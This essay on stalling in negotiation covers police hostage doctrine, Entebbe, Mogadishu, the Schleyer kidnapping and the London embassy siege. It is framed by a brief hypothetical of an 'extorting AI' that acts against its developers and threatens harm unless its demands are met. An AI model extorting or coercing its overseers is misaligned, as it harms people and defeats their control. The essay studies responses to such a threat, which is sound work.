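# Negotiation as a way to gain time, from hostage sieges to an extorting AI

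## How police came to use talk to gain time

Stalling means prolonging negotiations mainly to gain time. Police negotiators do it at sieges because a hostage-taker who is talking is usually not shooting, and a few more hours may calm him down or give a rescue team time to prepare. Governments at war have used truces to stall. Companies stall criminals who have locked their files so that engineers have time to restore the backups. Stalling doesn't require lying, since a negotiator can sincerely want a deal and still welcome the delay. Two tactics do involve deceit. In feigned bargaining, a negotiator has no intention of reaching, or of keeping, the agreement under discussion. In a false concession, a negotiator tells the other side that it is getting what it demanded when it is not.

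Negotiating to gain time is well documented in police work, where officers have taught it in classrooms since 1973 and have written down their reasons. Those reasons can help us judge whether the method would work in other cases. It might be needed against an extorting AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and threatens harm unless people meet its demands. No government appears to have published a doctrine for stalling such a system, so we can only draw inferences from sieges, and their reliability depends on how well we understand why delay works on people.

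### Munich and Brooklyn

Until the early 1970s, police who had cornered a gunman with hostages generally surrounded the building, ordered him to surrender and, if he refused, fired in tear gas or broke down the door. Chuck Wexler, who organised Boston's first training in hostage negotiation, recalls in PERF's *How a Detective Revolutionized Our Response to Hostage Situations* (2021) that officers relied mostly on ramming the door and storming in, which put their own lives and the hostages' at risk. (PERF is the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation.)

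In September 1972 eight members of Black September, a Palestinian militant group, attacked the Israeli team at the Munich Olympics, killed two people and took nine hostage. West German officials talked with them through the day and got them to postpone their deadline several times. That evening the police let the group take its hostages to an airfield outside the city, where officers were waiting to ambush them. The ambush failed, and all nine hostages died, along with five of the attackers and a policeman. Talking had gained the officials most of a day, but the police had not come up with a workable rescue in that time.

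Munich alarmed the New York police in particular because their city was full of foreign missions to the United Nations, the countries involved were American allies, and television had carried the siege live. Patrick Murphy, the police commissioner, ordered preparations. A committee of patrol officers, detectives, trainers and psychologists then wrote guidelines that gave top priority to the lives of everyone at the scene, including the criminals. The first version of the plan did not mention negotiators. In *Talk to Me*, the department's own account of its negotiators, Conlon (2018) lists two local disasters alongside Munich as causes: the Attica prison riot of 1971 and the Brooklyn bank robbery behind the film *Dog Day Afternoon*. Those two seem to have changed little at the time, but the police used them as case studies after taking up negotiation.

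Its first test came within months, in January 1973, when four men robbing John & Al's, a sporting-goods shop in Brooklyn, opened fire on the officers who answered the alarm. They killed one officer, wounded two and held eight hostages inside (eleven, according to PERF). Even some of the experts leaned towards force. Harvey Schlossberg, a detective with a doctorate in psychology, had arranged a telephone link to the city's leading psychologists, and one of them advised him to "lob in the gas". Schlossberg objected that the building was wooden and would probably burn. The psychologist thought everyone would probably get out if the police were fast enough.

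The police surrounded the shop and talked instead. After 47 hours the hostages were safe, the four men were in custody and nobody else had been harmed. It is hard to say how much the talking contributed. PERF credits Schlossberg with a two-day conversation, but its account also says the hostages escaped, rather than being released as part of a deal. The department's later review found that many people, some of them not police, had tried to negotiate, mostly without measurable success. The parts of the plan that worked best were containment and the decision not to storm the shop. Containment meant sealing off the shop so that the gunmen could not leave, spread out or receive help.

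The review led the department to pick specialists. The first class of negotiators, all detectives, finished in April 1973 after four weeks of training in subjects including psychology, firearms and electronic equipment. Detectives suited the work because they wore plain clothes, knew how to interview people and did not have to leave for the next radio call. Schlossberg provided the psychological expertise. Frank Bolz, a lieutenant with tactical experience, became the first commander. According to Conlon, his record stood at about 285 incidents and 850 released hostages by the time he retired in 1982. *Hostage Negotiations* (Bolz, 1982) describes the plan as one of containment and negotiation, with separate duties for separate units. The negotiators did not come from the tactical team, the armed unit that prepares and carries out an assault or rescue. Jack Cambria, a later commander, explains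 that an officer who has spent hours befriending a man should not also be the one who may suddenly have to shoot him. His explanation appears in *Negotiation Under Extreme Pressure* (Cambria, DeFilippo and colleagues, 2002), a conversation among three New York negotiators and one from the FBI.

Schlossberg called the approach "dynamic inactivity". Officers appear to be doing nothing while they work toward a peaceful ending and prepare for a violent one. By 1999 most American police departments with at least a hundred officers had adopted some version of New York's policy.

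### What the time is for

The FBI began its own research and training in 1973. In 1981 G. Wayne Fuselier, an Air Force psychologist, set out the reasoning for negotiating first over two issues of the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin. He begins by listing the police's options in order: contain the hostage-taker and negotiate, contain him and demand surrender, use gas, use snipers, or assault. Police can move down that list at any time, but they can hardly move back up it, because a man who has just survived an assault is unlikely to want to talk. Negotiating first therefore leaves the other options open. It also takes time, so the case for it depends on how the delay affects the situation.

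In the July 1981 FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin, Fuselier gives nine reasons why hostages are more likely to come out unharmed as time passes. Seven are about the hostage-taker and his relations with the people around him. The other two are that the police learn more and that the hostages get more chances to escape.

At the start, a hostage-taker is frightened and angry, and often drunk, but these states wear off without anyone persuading him of anything. Richard DeFilippo, the FBI negotiator in Cambria and colleagues, says that only time can sober such people up, whether they are full of alcohol, drugs or adrenaline. Conlon reports that violence in a standoff, if it happens, tends to happen within the first hour, so getting through that hour removes much of the danger. After that, the man begins to reason about his situation, which is bad.

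Meanwhile the captor gets hungry, thirsty and tired. When he asks for something, negotiators ask for something in return. Fuselier advises sending in exactly what the man asked for and no more. If he asks for sandwiches, he gets them without drinks or condiments, so that negotiators can bargain over the drinks next. Fuselier mentions documented cases in which a captor gave up a hostage for one cigarette. These small exchanges get the captor used to making deals and to seeing the other side honour them.

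His demands tend to shrink as well. A bank robber who first asked for a great deal of money may end up asking only for leniency in court or a promise that nobody will hurt him. This happens largely because he is surrounded. As the terrorism researcher Jenkins points out in *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life-and-Death Dramas*, kidnappers at a secret address can kill their hostages and disappear if they don't get what they want, but surrounded hostage-takers can't get away. If a surrounded man kills his hostages, he loses the only thing keeping the tactical team outside. The longer he thinks about this, the better a safe surrender looks, provided he wants to live.

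The last change is the bond that police call the Stockholm syndrome. Hostages may come to like their captor or resent the authorities, and the captor may come to like his hostages. The police want the captor to form this attachment because it is harder to kill someone you have got to know. It takes more than time. Fuselier says that the bond hardly develops if the captor abuses the hostages, hoods them or keeps them in another room, so the negotiator gives him reasons to speak to them, such as asking him to find out their names or whether anyone needs medicine. But hostages who have grown friendly with their captor give the police unreliable information, and some have died because they stood up during an assault when officers had ordered them to lie down. The bond may also matter less than its fame suggests. *Hostage Negotiation* (Miller, 2005), a psychologist's review of the field, calls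 it uncommon in crises that last only a few hours, and Hugh McGowan, who ran the New York team for thirteen years, says in Cambria and colleagues that most of his jobs took two or three hours.

The police also use time to improve their position, and talk helps with this directly. A negotiator who bargains early for a sick hostage gets a person out of danger and gains a witness who can describe the room. The team also learns from the conversation how many captors there are, what state they are in and where they stand. Meanwhile, the tactical team can find positions, fetch equipment and rehearse its entry. In New York in 1984, a woman who had killed two infants was holding a third infant and a large knife behind a gate that officers on the fire escape could not get through. Robert Louden, one of the negotiators, kept her occupied with talk and prayer while the tactical team came down the side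 of the building on ropes to the only window without a gate. The team separated her from the baby, who lived.

For that to work, the woman only had to keep her attention on Louden. She did not have to grow calmer or change her mind. Waiting for a hostage-taker to change works only if fatigue, hunger or affection can alter him, but using the time to prepare something useful requires only that he keep waiting.

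Both uses have limits. Fuselier warns that bored and tired officers make mistakes and may do something rash to end the siege. Miller sees a similar danger in the hostage taker, whose fatigue helps the police up to a point, but who becomes irritable and impulsive when totally exhausted. Commanders also lose patience. McGowan admits that he used to tell his chiefs that, according to the FBI, the average siege lasted ten to twelve hours. A chief would then stop pressing him to end the siege, since someone else would be on duty by that time, and when it ended after three hours, the chief congratulated McGowan on beating the FBI's average.

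Davis (1993), in *Hostage Negotiations*, recommends using time as a weapon and thinks police negotiate too little, but he accepts force when intelligence clearly shows that hostages are about to die, or when captors kill after police have contained them and begun to talk. Fuselier agrees about the second case, because a captor who has killed during negotiations will probably kill again.

### Getting past a deadline

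A hostage-taker sets a deadline to try to control the timing, and the standard response is to avoid treating it as a deadline. The negotiator does not ask how long he has and never sets a deadline himself. When a man demands half a million dollars and a car within thirty minutes, Fuselier would have the negotiator repeat this back as a wish for some money and transport as soon as possible, and say he will start working on it. The team writes the deadline down and, in Miller's version, nobody mentions it to the hostage-taker again unless he brings it up.

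Shortly before the deadline, the negotiator changes the subject. If a hostage-taker has demanded a car by two o'clock, Fuselier suggests telling him at four minutes to two that the food he requested earlier has arrived, and asking how he would like it delivered. He now has a decision to make and something to gain by making it, and two o'clock passes while they talk. If he notices, he can say that he forgot. Miller thinks some hostage-takers do this on purpose, to back down without losing face. He counts a deadline that passes without anyone being hurt among the signs that a negotiation is going well.

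The negotiator's lack of authority is useful here. He can promise to try to persuade his boss, then come back later and say he is sorry but he failed. DeFilippo says his people won't let him do it, and McGowan's team used to blame the FBI. Each appeal to his superiors takes time, and the refusal comes from somebody the hostage-taker isn't talking to.

Miller writes that very few deaths have resulted directly from a missed deadline, especially in the robberies and domestic disputes that make up most police sieges. It would be rash to assume the same of captors who planned the event and chose the deadline in advance.

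### How well it works

The usual claim is that containment and negotiation end 95 per cent of hostage crises without the death of a hostage or a hostage-taker. Miller reports this figure and calls it remarkable, but he does not say who did the count. He cites six earlier works at the start of his section and none beside the figure, so a reader cannot tell which of them it came from, or which years and cities it covers.

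According to the same paragraph, fewer than 20 per cent of the critical incidents that police deal with involve hostage-taking. The rest are mostly people who have barricaded themselves in alone or who threaten suicide. If the 95 per cent success rate covers everything that negotiators attend, it is a poor guide to hostage cases. For example, if twenty of a hundred call-outs involved hostages and five of the hundred ended in a death, the success rate for hostage cases could be anywhere from 75 per cent, if all five deaths happened in them, to 100 per cent, if none did. Miller's wording suggests that the figure is for hostage crises only, which would remove the problem, but nobody can check this without the original count.

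Nor does the figure show what the talking added. Many of these sieges might have ended quietly anyway, given a perimeter and some patience. My own reading, if a report may be forgiven for having one, would be out of place here, but the comparison with assaults at least has

 a known count behind it.

*Numbered Lives* (Jenkins, Johnson and Ronfeldt, 1977), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined 77 international hostage episodes. Its best-known result, which Jenkins repeated decades later in The Hill's *A grim choice*, is that 79 percent of the hostages who died did so during the rescue. Jenkins notes that this is a share of the dead, not of everyone the captors held. It is therefore not a hostage's chance of dying in an assault, which also depends on how many hostages survived assaults.

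The comparison also makes negotiation look better than it is because, as Miller explains, police tend to assault when talks have failed and the killing has started or is about to. RAND later described the 77 episodes as including kidnappings as well as sieges, and Dolnik (2003), in *Contrasting Dynamics of Crisis*, notes that most kidnappings lack the containment that police doctrine depends on. According to *Hostage Negotiation a Matter of Life and Death*, a text on the CIA's website, only 12 per cent of those who died in hostage incidents died during the assault. This figure and RAND's can't both describe the same set of events. Jenkins helped to do the RAND count, which is a reason to prefer his figure, but not a reason to apply it to an ordinary police siege.

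He also thinks that the pattern has changed. Looking at jihadist kidnappings since 2001, he estimated that a hostage's risk of death was about 25 per cent in a rescue attempt, and that the risk of murder was more than 60 per cent for hostages who were neither ransomed nor rescued. With captors like these, waiting is more dangerous than a rescue attempt. Police writers are less sure that terrorists differ from other hostage-takers. Fuselier and Noesner, writing for the FBI in 1990, denied that a terrorist siege calls for a substantially different approach from a criminal one. But Jenkins (1981), in *Embassies Under Siege*, had already predicted that governments would go on resisting terrorists' demands, and that sieges would grow longer and end in force more often. A negotiator in such a siege may well be talking to a man whom the tactical team is about to attack, which makes the doctrine's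 teaching on honesty somewhat harder to follow.

### The rule against lying, and its exception

McGowan's negotiators began by giving their names and asking, "Do you want me to lie to you?" No hostage-taker ever said yes. The question set up a bargain in which the negotiator would tell the truth and the two would keep talking even if the man didn't like it. Fuselier's rule is also to be honest, because agreements come more easily when both sides have kept the earlier ones.

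There are practical reasons not to trick a hostage-taker. He can often find out, and the police then lose the trust they spent hours building while the hostages are still inside. Fuselier gives the example of drugged coffee, which he says is usually easy to detect. He advises particular caution with paranoid schizophrenics, whom he describes as usually above average in intelligence, and with antisocial personalities, who expect tricks because they use them themselves.

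Promises made during a siege also matter after it ends. Louden once persuaded two men who had shot at police in Brooklyn to come out by agreeing to book them in Manhattan. Afterward, the duty officer asked whether he really had to drive them across the bridge, and Louden said he would like him to, since that was the promise. He contrasts this with a prison siege in North Carolina, where officials had agreed to move an inmate to another prison. They drove him to its gate and back, reasoning that they had never said he could stay. Louden calls that a dangerous precedent because the next hostage-taker will be harder to convince.

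Negotiators who are honest in this sense can still withhold information and mislead. They do not volunteer that a wounded officer has died. DeFilippo admits that they will discuss some demands, without refusing them, that they have no intention of meeting. He presents this as compatible with not lying, and everything they say may be true, but they are only pretending to bargain over those demands. Fuselier wants the commander to warn the negotiator before any police action, partly because a negotiator caught by surprise may struggle to invent a cover story.

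Once the police have decided to attack, Fuselier reverses the rule. The negotiator should keep talking and begin to concede the main demands, telling the hostage-taker that the car is on its way or the aeroplane is waiting at the airport. Hostage-takers lower their guard when they believe they have arranged their escape. The tactical team should go in while the man is celebrating, before he starts to worry about where the car is. Fuselier expects some negotiators to find this hard after hours of building a friendship. The lie has to last only a few minutes, and the police will no longer need the man's trust by the time he could discover it.

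## False concessions before the rescues at Entebbe and Mogadishu

Fuselier's lie only had to last a few minutes, but in two hijackings of the 1970s, governments that seemed to be giving in kept the hijackers waiting much longer. The delay lasted more than two days at Entebbe in 1976 and several hours at Mogadishu in 1977, and both times an armed unit used it to reach the hostages. The Israeli government probably meant its offer when it made it, whereas the West German message at Mogadishu was false from the start, although people often tell the two as the same story.

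### Entebbe

On Sunday 27 June 1976, two Germans and two Palestinians boarded an Air France flight from Tel Aviv to Paris at its stop in Athens and hijacked it. They refuelled in Libya and flew on to Entebbe in Uganda, where the ruler, Idi Amin, welcomed them and three more men seem to have joined them. The plane carried 248 passengers, according to *Keine „Atempause“* (Eikel, 2013), a history based on West German government files. The hijackers threatened to kill the passengers unless five governments freed 53 prisoners. Israel held 40 of these prisoners, according to *Israel Bows to Hijackers’ Demands; Asks France to Conduct Negotiations* (JTA, 1976), a news agency report from the week of the hijacking.

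The timeline below combines these two accounts with reports by The Jerusalem Post and Israel National News on government records Israel declassified in June 2026. Central European Time (CET) was an hour behind Israeli time.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mon 28 June, 02:15 CET | The plane lands at Entebbe. |
| Tue 29 June | The hijackers demand the 53 prisoners by 13:00 CET on Thursday. |
| Wed 30 June | The hijackers free 40 to 50 hostages. At 23:05 Baruch Bar-Lev, a former Israeli attaché in Uganda, urges Amin by telephone to save the rest. |
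| Thu 1 July, 11:00 CET | Israel's ambassador tells Bonn that Israel will free some prisoners in exchange for all the hostages. |
| Thu 1 July, 13:00 Israeli time | Israeli radio announces that the government will negotiate. |
| Later on Thursday | About 100 more freed hostages leave for Paris. The hijackers move the deadline to 12:00 CET on Sunday. |
| Fri 2 July | Mordechai Gur, the army's chief of staff, shows ministers a detailed rescue plan for the first time. |
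| Sat 3 July, 14:00 Israeli time | The cabinet meets. The aircraft take off at 15:30, before it has voted. |
| Around midnight, 3–4 July | Four transport planes land at Entebbe and soldiers storm the terminal. |

The new deadline gave Israel another 71 hours, of which it used a little under 60. The offer can have gained those hours only if it came before the extension, and sources disagree about the order of events on Thursday. JTA reported that the hijackers had extended the deadline "last night", before Israel offered anything, while Eikel puts the extension after the offer. Eikel's order is more likely, because Yitzhak Rabin, the prime minister, later described a cabinet deciding as the ultimatum was about to run out, and ministers who already had until Sunday would not have been in such a hurry.

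The deadline might have slipped anyway. Amin was due at a summit of African leaders in Mauritius, and the West German ambassador thought this was partly why he wanted to avoid bloodshed. Amin flew there on Thursday and came back on Saturday evening. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, doubted that the hijackers would start shooting people in a friendly African country, but Israel's ministers could hardly risk a hundred lives on that.

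They needed the time. Gur had at first told them that the army could kill the hijackers but could not bring the hostages home. The army didn't know whether some hostages were still on the plane, or whether the hijackers had rigged it with explosives. Shimon Peres, the defence minister, warned Rabin in a note that even the smaller operation would take two nights and a day to prepare.

The hijackers then made a rescue easier by letting about 140 people go. Gur cited information from them when he presented the final plan. Most of them were not Israeli, so their release also eased a diplomatic worry about killing foreigners in a raid. Meanwhile the army built mock-ups of the airport, as Rommen (2026) reports in *Israel declassifies Entebbe raid documents on eve of 50th anniversary*. On Friday Gur still lacked some of the intelligence he wanted, but by Saturday he rated the chances of success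 as high. The plan was to send about 200 men.

Three hostages died in the crossfire, along with Yonatan Netanyahu, who commanded the assault force. Six more hostages and five Israeli soldiers were wounded. The Israelis killed all the hijackers and dozens of Ugandan soldiers. They freed 102 hostages, according to JNS's *Israel declassifies Entebbe files on 50th anniversary* (2026). A fourth hostage, Dora Bloch, had fallen ill earlier in the week and was in a Kampala hospital during the raid. Ugandan soldiers murdered her afterwards on Amin's orders.

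### Did Israel mean its offer?

The archives' summary, as reported by Israel National News, supports the view that the talks were a ruse. It says that once the hijackers had separated the Israelis from the others, Israel had to buy time and delay the ultimatum as much as possible. Gur's advice also supports this view. He recommended accepting the demands if the army could not rescue the hostages, but only after drawing out the negotiations until the last moment. According to documents from the Israel State Archives, Israeli ministers had favored the same tactic during the Munich attack of 1972, when they wanted the Germans to negotiate until a rescue force was ready.

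Rabin denied on the day of the raid that Israel's offer to free prisoners had been a trick to gain time. "This was not a time-saving tactic," he told parliament in his *Speech to Knesset on the Rescue at Entebbe* (1976), adding that Israel would have honoured the offer if it had found no other way. He had some reason to say this whether or not it was true, since admitting to a trick would have made the next hijackers less likely to believe an Israeli offer. But after the raid's success, he could have called the talks a ruse and avoided admitting that he had been ready to free convicted killers.

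Yehuda Avner, an adviser to Rabin, described what Rabin said in private in a 2010 memoir, which JTA's *Why the Entebbe rescue almost didn’t happen* summarises. In the memoir, Rabin tells his ministers that the talks will be "in earnest, not a tactical ruse to gain time". Avner was writing 34 years later, and this is so close to Rabin's public speech that he may have confused the two. Peres's reaction is more useful evidence. He objected that Israel would be freeing people who had murdered civilians, which would have been an odd complaint if nobody intended to keep the promise. He eventually joined everyone else in voting for the talks.

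The exchange was still possible on Saturday afternoon. Rabin told the cabinet that it might free most of the Israelis in return for 40 prisoners, and that he had a duty to tell them so. Maoz (1981), in *The Decision to Raid Entebbe*, concluded that the ministers' choices fitted a model of rational decision-making better than the usual picture of leaders thinking badly under stress. On that reading, they offered a deal for lack of a better option and dropped it once they had one.

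The offer of 1 July was most likely sincere, at least on Rabin's part, although Gur valued it for the time it would gain. Over the next two days, the bargaining became a pretence. As the plan took shape, Peres suggested holding a press conference about the continuing talks with the French. Yigal Allon, the foreign minister, took charge of misleading diplomats and the press, and proposed letting a scheduled El Al flight from South Africa go ahead so that nothing looked unusual. The government also decided not to answer American questions about a suspicious aircraft at Ben-Gurion airport. The talks continued while the planes were in the air. Entebbe is not a clear example of a false concession, because nobody falsely told the hijackers that the prisoners were on their way.

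This sequence probably made the deception easier, because only a small group had to carry it out, and only for a day or two. On Thursday the ministers had little to hide, because they had no workable rescue plan. JTA listed Entebbe's location, which appeared to rule out a rescue, among the reasons for the government's decision.

### The Schleyer kidnapping

West Germany held six of the prisoners on the Entebbe list and had decided on 29 June not to release them. None of Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's ministers disagreed when he asked. Eikel traces this firmness to February 1975, when the government had flown jailed militants to Yemen in exchange for Peter Lorenz, a kidnapped politician. After Israel made its offer, the interior minister was willing to release the six if necessary and the justice minister was not, but the raid took place before the government had to decide.

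Fourteen months after the hijacking, the West German government again faced a demand to release prisoners. On 5 September 1977 the Red Army Faction (RAF), a West German left-wing militant group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' federation, and killed his driver and three policemen. The kidnappers wanted their imprisoned comrades released. The government did not give them a clear answer. It communicated through Denis Payot, a Geneva lawyer, and asked for proof that Schleyer was alive.

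Proof of life is reasonable to ask for and takes time to supply. In one message reproduced by the Social History Portal, Schleyer gives his brother-in-law's family nickname and the current surname of the granddaughter of a mathematician called Euler. These look like answers to questions meant to show he was alive. He adds that his guards expect this to be the last such message before his release and are pressing for a decision.

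The kidnappers soon realised that the talks were a delaying tactic. In their statement of 13 September, printed in Social History Portal's *The Schleyer Communiqués*, they told Payot to stop taking part in delays that made room for "a military solution". They complained that they had already extended their ultimatum several times in nine days, but they then waited another five weeks.

The police could not rescue Schleyer until they knew where he was. Within days of the kidnapping, a local policeman reported a suspicious flat in a tower block near Cologne. Schleyer was being held there, but the report never reached the people running the search. The kidnappers moved him out of the country, and the government found no way to save him in the weeks it gained. Höcherl, a former federal minister, later wrote an official report for Schmidt on the failures of the manhunt (Höcherl, 1978).

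### Lufthansa flight 181

On 13 October four Palestinians hijacked the *Landshut*, a Lufthansa plane flying from Mallorca to Frankfurt with 86 passengers and five crew, to support the kidnappers' demands. Wadi Haddad, whose group had carried out the Entebbe hijacking, organised this one with the RAF. The hijackers knew about Entebbe and named their unit after the code name of the German woman who had died there.

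The plane went to Rome, Cyprus, Bahrain, Dubai, Aden and finally Mogadishu, in Somalia. Schmidt sent Hans-Jürgen Wischnewski, a minister of state, after it, but the West Germans had little control over events at most of these stops. In Dubai the defence minister of the United Arab Emirates led the talks. According to Special Ops, a military website, the plane took off from there 40 minutes before the hijackers' first deadline for blowing it up. The deadline therefore passed while the plane was in the air, and Bonn's diplomacy probably had little to do with that. Wischnewski followed, but the authorities in Aden refused to let him land, as The Press' *Hijackers murder pilot, give new deadline in Somalia* (1977) reported.

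| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thu 13 October | The hijackers seize the plane. |
| Sun 16 October | The plane leaves Dubai 40 minutes before the deadline and flies to Aden, where the hijackers murder the captain, Jürgen Schumann. |
| Mon 17 October, early morning | The plane lands at Mogadishu. The hijackers set a new deadline. |
| Later on Monday | A West German diplomat tells them that the prisoners are coming. |
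| Tue 18 October, about 02:05 in Mogadishu (00:05 in Germany) | West German police storm the plane. |
| Tue 18 October | The RAF kills Schleyer. |

Mogadishu was different because the Somali government was willing to help. Wischnewski got its permission for an assault by GSG 9, the police unit West Germany set up after Munich. The unit's commander, Ulrich Wegener, had been in Entebbe the year before, gathering information about the hijackers and their Ugandan helpers.

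As the deadline approached, the hijackers tied the hostages' hands with stockings and poured the plane's remaining alcohol over them, apparently so that they would burn. A West German diplomat in the control tower then told the hijackers that Bonn would release eleven prisoners and fly them to Mogadishu, though Bonn had no intention of doing so. Time's *Terror and Triumph at Mogadishu* reports that the hijackers untied the hostages after hearing the promise.

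Exactly how much time the lie gained is unclear. According to Live and Let's Fly, a travel blog and so not the best authority, the ultimatum was nine hours and the message arrived minutes before it expired. That would put the message in the afternoon and the time gained at roughly ten hours. Time's account seems to say that the hijackers tied up the hostages in the evening, which would make the gain smaller. Either way, GSG 9 attacked while the hijackers were still waiting for the prisoners.

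The police killed three of the four hijackers. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The GSG 9 Frees Hostages*, the hostages on the plane were unharmed, so the captain was the only one of the 91 people on board to die.

The rescue could not save Schleyer because he was being held elsewhere. His kidnappers killed him within a day of it, 43 days after they had taken him, and left his body in the boot of a car in France. Schmidt seems to have accepted that his policy might lead to deaths. "The killing of individuals must be accepted," he told Wischnewski by telephone while the minister was in Dubai, according to the publisher's description of a book by Rupps. In both Schleyer's case and Dora Bloch's, the rescue saved the hostages in one place, but people on the hijackers' side killed a captive in another.

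### Why the hijackers believed it

The diplomat at Mogadishu told the hijackers that West Germany would release eleven prisoners and fly them to Somalia. Collecting the prisoners and making the flight would take many hours, so the hijackers had no reason to be suspicious when nobody arrived that evening. If the diplomat had claimed that the prisoners were already at the airport, the hijackers would have asked to see them.

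At Entebbe, the excuse for delay was that a deal needed the cooperation of several governments. France was negotiating on Israel's behalf, and the prisoners the hijackers wanted freed were held in five countries. The Israeli minister Israel Galili warned that the hijackers might derail any agreement if Kenya refused to hand over its five prisoners. This real obstacle also gave the hijackers an innocent explanation for the slow progress.

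The hijackers had few ways to check whether the concessions were real. At Mogadishu they depended on the control tower for news of the prisoners and could not verify that any had left for an airport in Germany. The Entebbe hijackers had better sources in Amin and the radio, and two German officials sent to Uganda believed that the group's leaders were directing them from elsewhere. Through these sources the hijackers could confirm that Israel had made its offer, because Israel had broadcast it, but not whether the cabinet would still stand by it on Saturday. Rabin had also asked newspaper editors not to publish details that might endanger the hostages.

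Both governments had kept such bargains before. Israel had freed prisoners in 1968 to recover the passengers of a plane hijacked to Algeria, and in 1969 to recover two Israelis held in Syria. West Germany had flown militants out in exchange for Lorenz. The hijackers had reason to doubt West Germany's promise, because it had refused to give in to hostage-takers since April 1975, but in the Lorenz exchange the same government had done what it was now promising to do.

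The Mogadishu hijackers also badly wanted the promise to be true, though this is partly inference, since nobody recorded what they were thinking. They would have won if it was true, and otherwise could only surrender or blow up the plane with themselves inside it. Waiting a few more hours to find out must have seemed worthwhile.

Schleyer's kidnappers also wanted a deal, although they did not trust the West German government. In the second week they correctly accused it of stalling, but they kept him alive for another five weeks, presumably because killing him would not have freed any prisoners.

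## Captors who suspected a rescue in London and Lima

Schleyer's kidnappers worked out from the government's slow replies that it was stalling. The gunmen at the Iranian embassy in London in 1980 and the rebels at the Japanese ambassador's residence in Lima in 1996 and 1997 had more direct evidence. They noticed strange sounds or digging nearby and concluded that soldiers were preparing to enter. Both groups complained, then kept negotiating, in Lima for more than six weeks. Soldiers eventually stormed both buildings and saved nearly all the remaining hostages.

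### Six days in London

On the morning of 30 April 1980, six gunmen took over the Iranian embassy in Kensington and captured 26 people. The gunmen were Iranian Arabs, trained and armed by Iraq, who wanted autonomy for Khuzestan, an oil-producing province of Iran. They threatened to blow up the embassy and everyone in it unless Iran freed 91 Arab prisoners by noon the next day. They also demanded safe passage out of Britain.

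The British authorities couldn't free prisoners in Iran, and the Iranian government, which accused Britain and America of sponsoring the attack, did not help. Margaret Thatcher's government could have granted safe passage but quickly decided not to. The police negotiators, led by Max Vernon, therefore had only small things to trade. They passed a field telephone through a window and used it to talk to the gunmen's leader, whom the hostages knew as Salim.

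The first deadline went much as police doctrine predicts. The police doubted that the gunmen could blow up the building, so they talked Salim into moving the deadline from noon to two o'clock. They then let two o'clock pass, and nothing happened. That afternoon he reduced his demands, asking only that the British media broadcast a statement of his group's grievances and that ambassadors from three Arab countries arrange the safe passage. Over the first five days he released five hostages, some because they were ill and two in exchange for a broadcast. One of the sick was Chris Cramer of the BBC, who had exaggerated his symptoms to get out. Police officers rode in the ambulance to question him.

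The gunmen knew very little about the people they were dealing with. In Gulf News' *Iranian embassy siege scars can't be hidden*, Mustapha Karkouti, a journalist among the hostages, says the gunmen's Iraqi handlers had told them that British police carried no guns and mostly helped old people across the road. The gunmen expected Iran to give in. Karkouti and two other hostages tried to persuade Salim to end the siege peacefully by inviting journalists in, making a statement and releasing everyone in front of the cameras. Vernon later said that by the fourth day he thought the gunmen were about to surrender and the police only had to wait.

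Meanwhile, soldiers from the Special Air Service (SAS), the army's counter-terrorist regiment, used the time to look for a way in. One team had moved into the building next door before dawn on the second day, with a rough plan for an emergency. The embassy's caretaker then told them that there was a steel door behind the front door and armoured glass in the lower windows, so they gave up the idea of battering their way in on the ground floor. On the fourth night they climbed onto the roof, unlocked a skylight and tied ropes to the chimneys.

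The people waiting outside the embassy did not all want the same result from the delay. Some of these soldiers did not want the talks to succeed. "We didn't want them to surrender," Robin Horsfall, one of the SAS men, said in the documentary that Karkouti describes, though he had no say in the decision.

### Mice, gas mains and low-flying aircraft

On the second evening Salim heard noises coming from the Ethiopian embassy next door. According to the usual account, technicians were drilling into the shared wall to plant listening devices. Salim asked one of his hostages, a police constable named Trevor Lock, what the sound was, and Lock said it was mice.

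The government's emergency committee tried to hide the drilling under other noise. It had the gas company start digging in a nearby road, as though repairing a main, but this upset the gunmen too, so the workmen stopped. Planes approaching Heathrow then flew low over the embassy instead. The planes were a better choice because Salim could not mistake them for men breaking in, whereas a road drill sounded too much like the drilling it was meant to hide.

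By the fourth day Salim had also realised that the authorities were stalling. The BBC had broadcast his statement the evening before in a form he considered shortened and wrong. Shortly after six in the morning he accused the authorities of deceiving him and demanded an Arab ambassador. The negotiator told him that the Foreign Office was still arranging it. This was partly true, since British diplomats had approached several Arab embassies, but Salim recognised it as another delay and retaliated by announcing that the British hostages would now be the last to leave. He also threatened to kill someone unless Tony Crabb, a BBC manager, came back to the embassy. Crabb took nearly ten hours to get there. Salim then gave up two hostages in return for a police guarantee that the BBC would broadcast a new statement.

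He called the talks dishonest and made a deal in them on the same day. The deal gave him something he could check by listening to the news.

On the last morning, Salim woke Lock at dawn, convinced that somebody had got into the building. Lock searched and found nobody. Later Salim showed him the most famous sign of a rescue, a bulge in the wall on the Ethiopian side. Lock said he didn't believe an assault was coming, but Salim was not persuaded and moved the male hostages to another room.

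The National Army Museum attributes the bulge to the planting of listening devices, and other accounts say workmen removed bricks until little more than plaster was left. Phillips (2020), in *The Iranian Embassy Siege*, argues that workmen never removed any bricks. A police surveyor examined the Ethiopian embassy two days after the assault and recorded no missing bricks and no holes in the shared wall. The Ethiopians were seeking compensation, so the Ethiopian official who watched the survey had a strong reason to point out any damage. Neither the Home Office's internal history nor the soldiers' memoirs mention the removal of bricks. Phillips also asks why the soldiers didn't go through the wall if they had prepared a way through it.

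This is an argument from silence, but a strong one, because the surveyor's job was to record this sort of damage. His report also says that the police never occupied the Ethiopian embassy, which counts against the story about drilling, though technicians might have come and gone, and small holes are easy to miss. If Phillips is right, the sign that alarmed Salim most was an old wall with loose plaster. Salim was still right that soldiers were about to attack, but they came through the roof and the windows rather than the wall he was watching.

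According to Phillips, Lock also believed that the police had tampered with the wall. If so, his reassurance was at least misleading. It was especially useful to the negotiators outside because it came from a hostage whom Salim had chosen to consult.

### The killing and the last telephone call

Talks between the Foreign Office and the Arab diplomats reached stalemate on the fifth day because the diplomats wanted to offer the gunmen safe passage and the government would not allow it. At 13:00 on the sixth day, Salim said he would kill a hostage unless he could speak to an ambassador within 45 minutes. At 13:45 the police heard three shots. The gunmen had killed Abbas Lavasani, the embassy's press officer.

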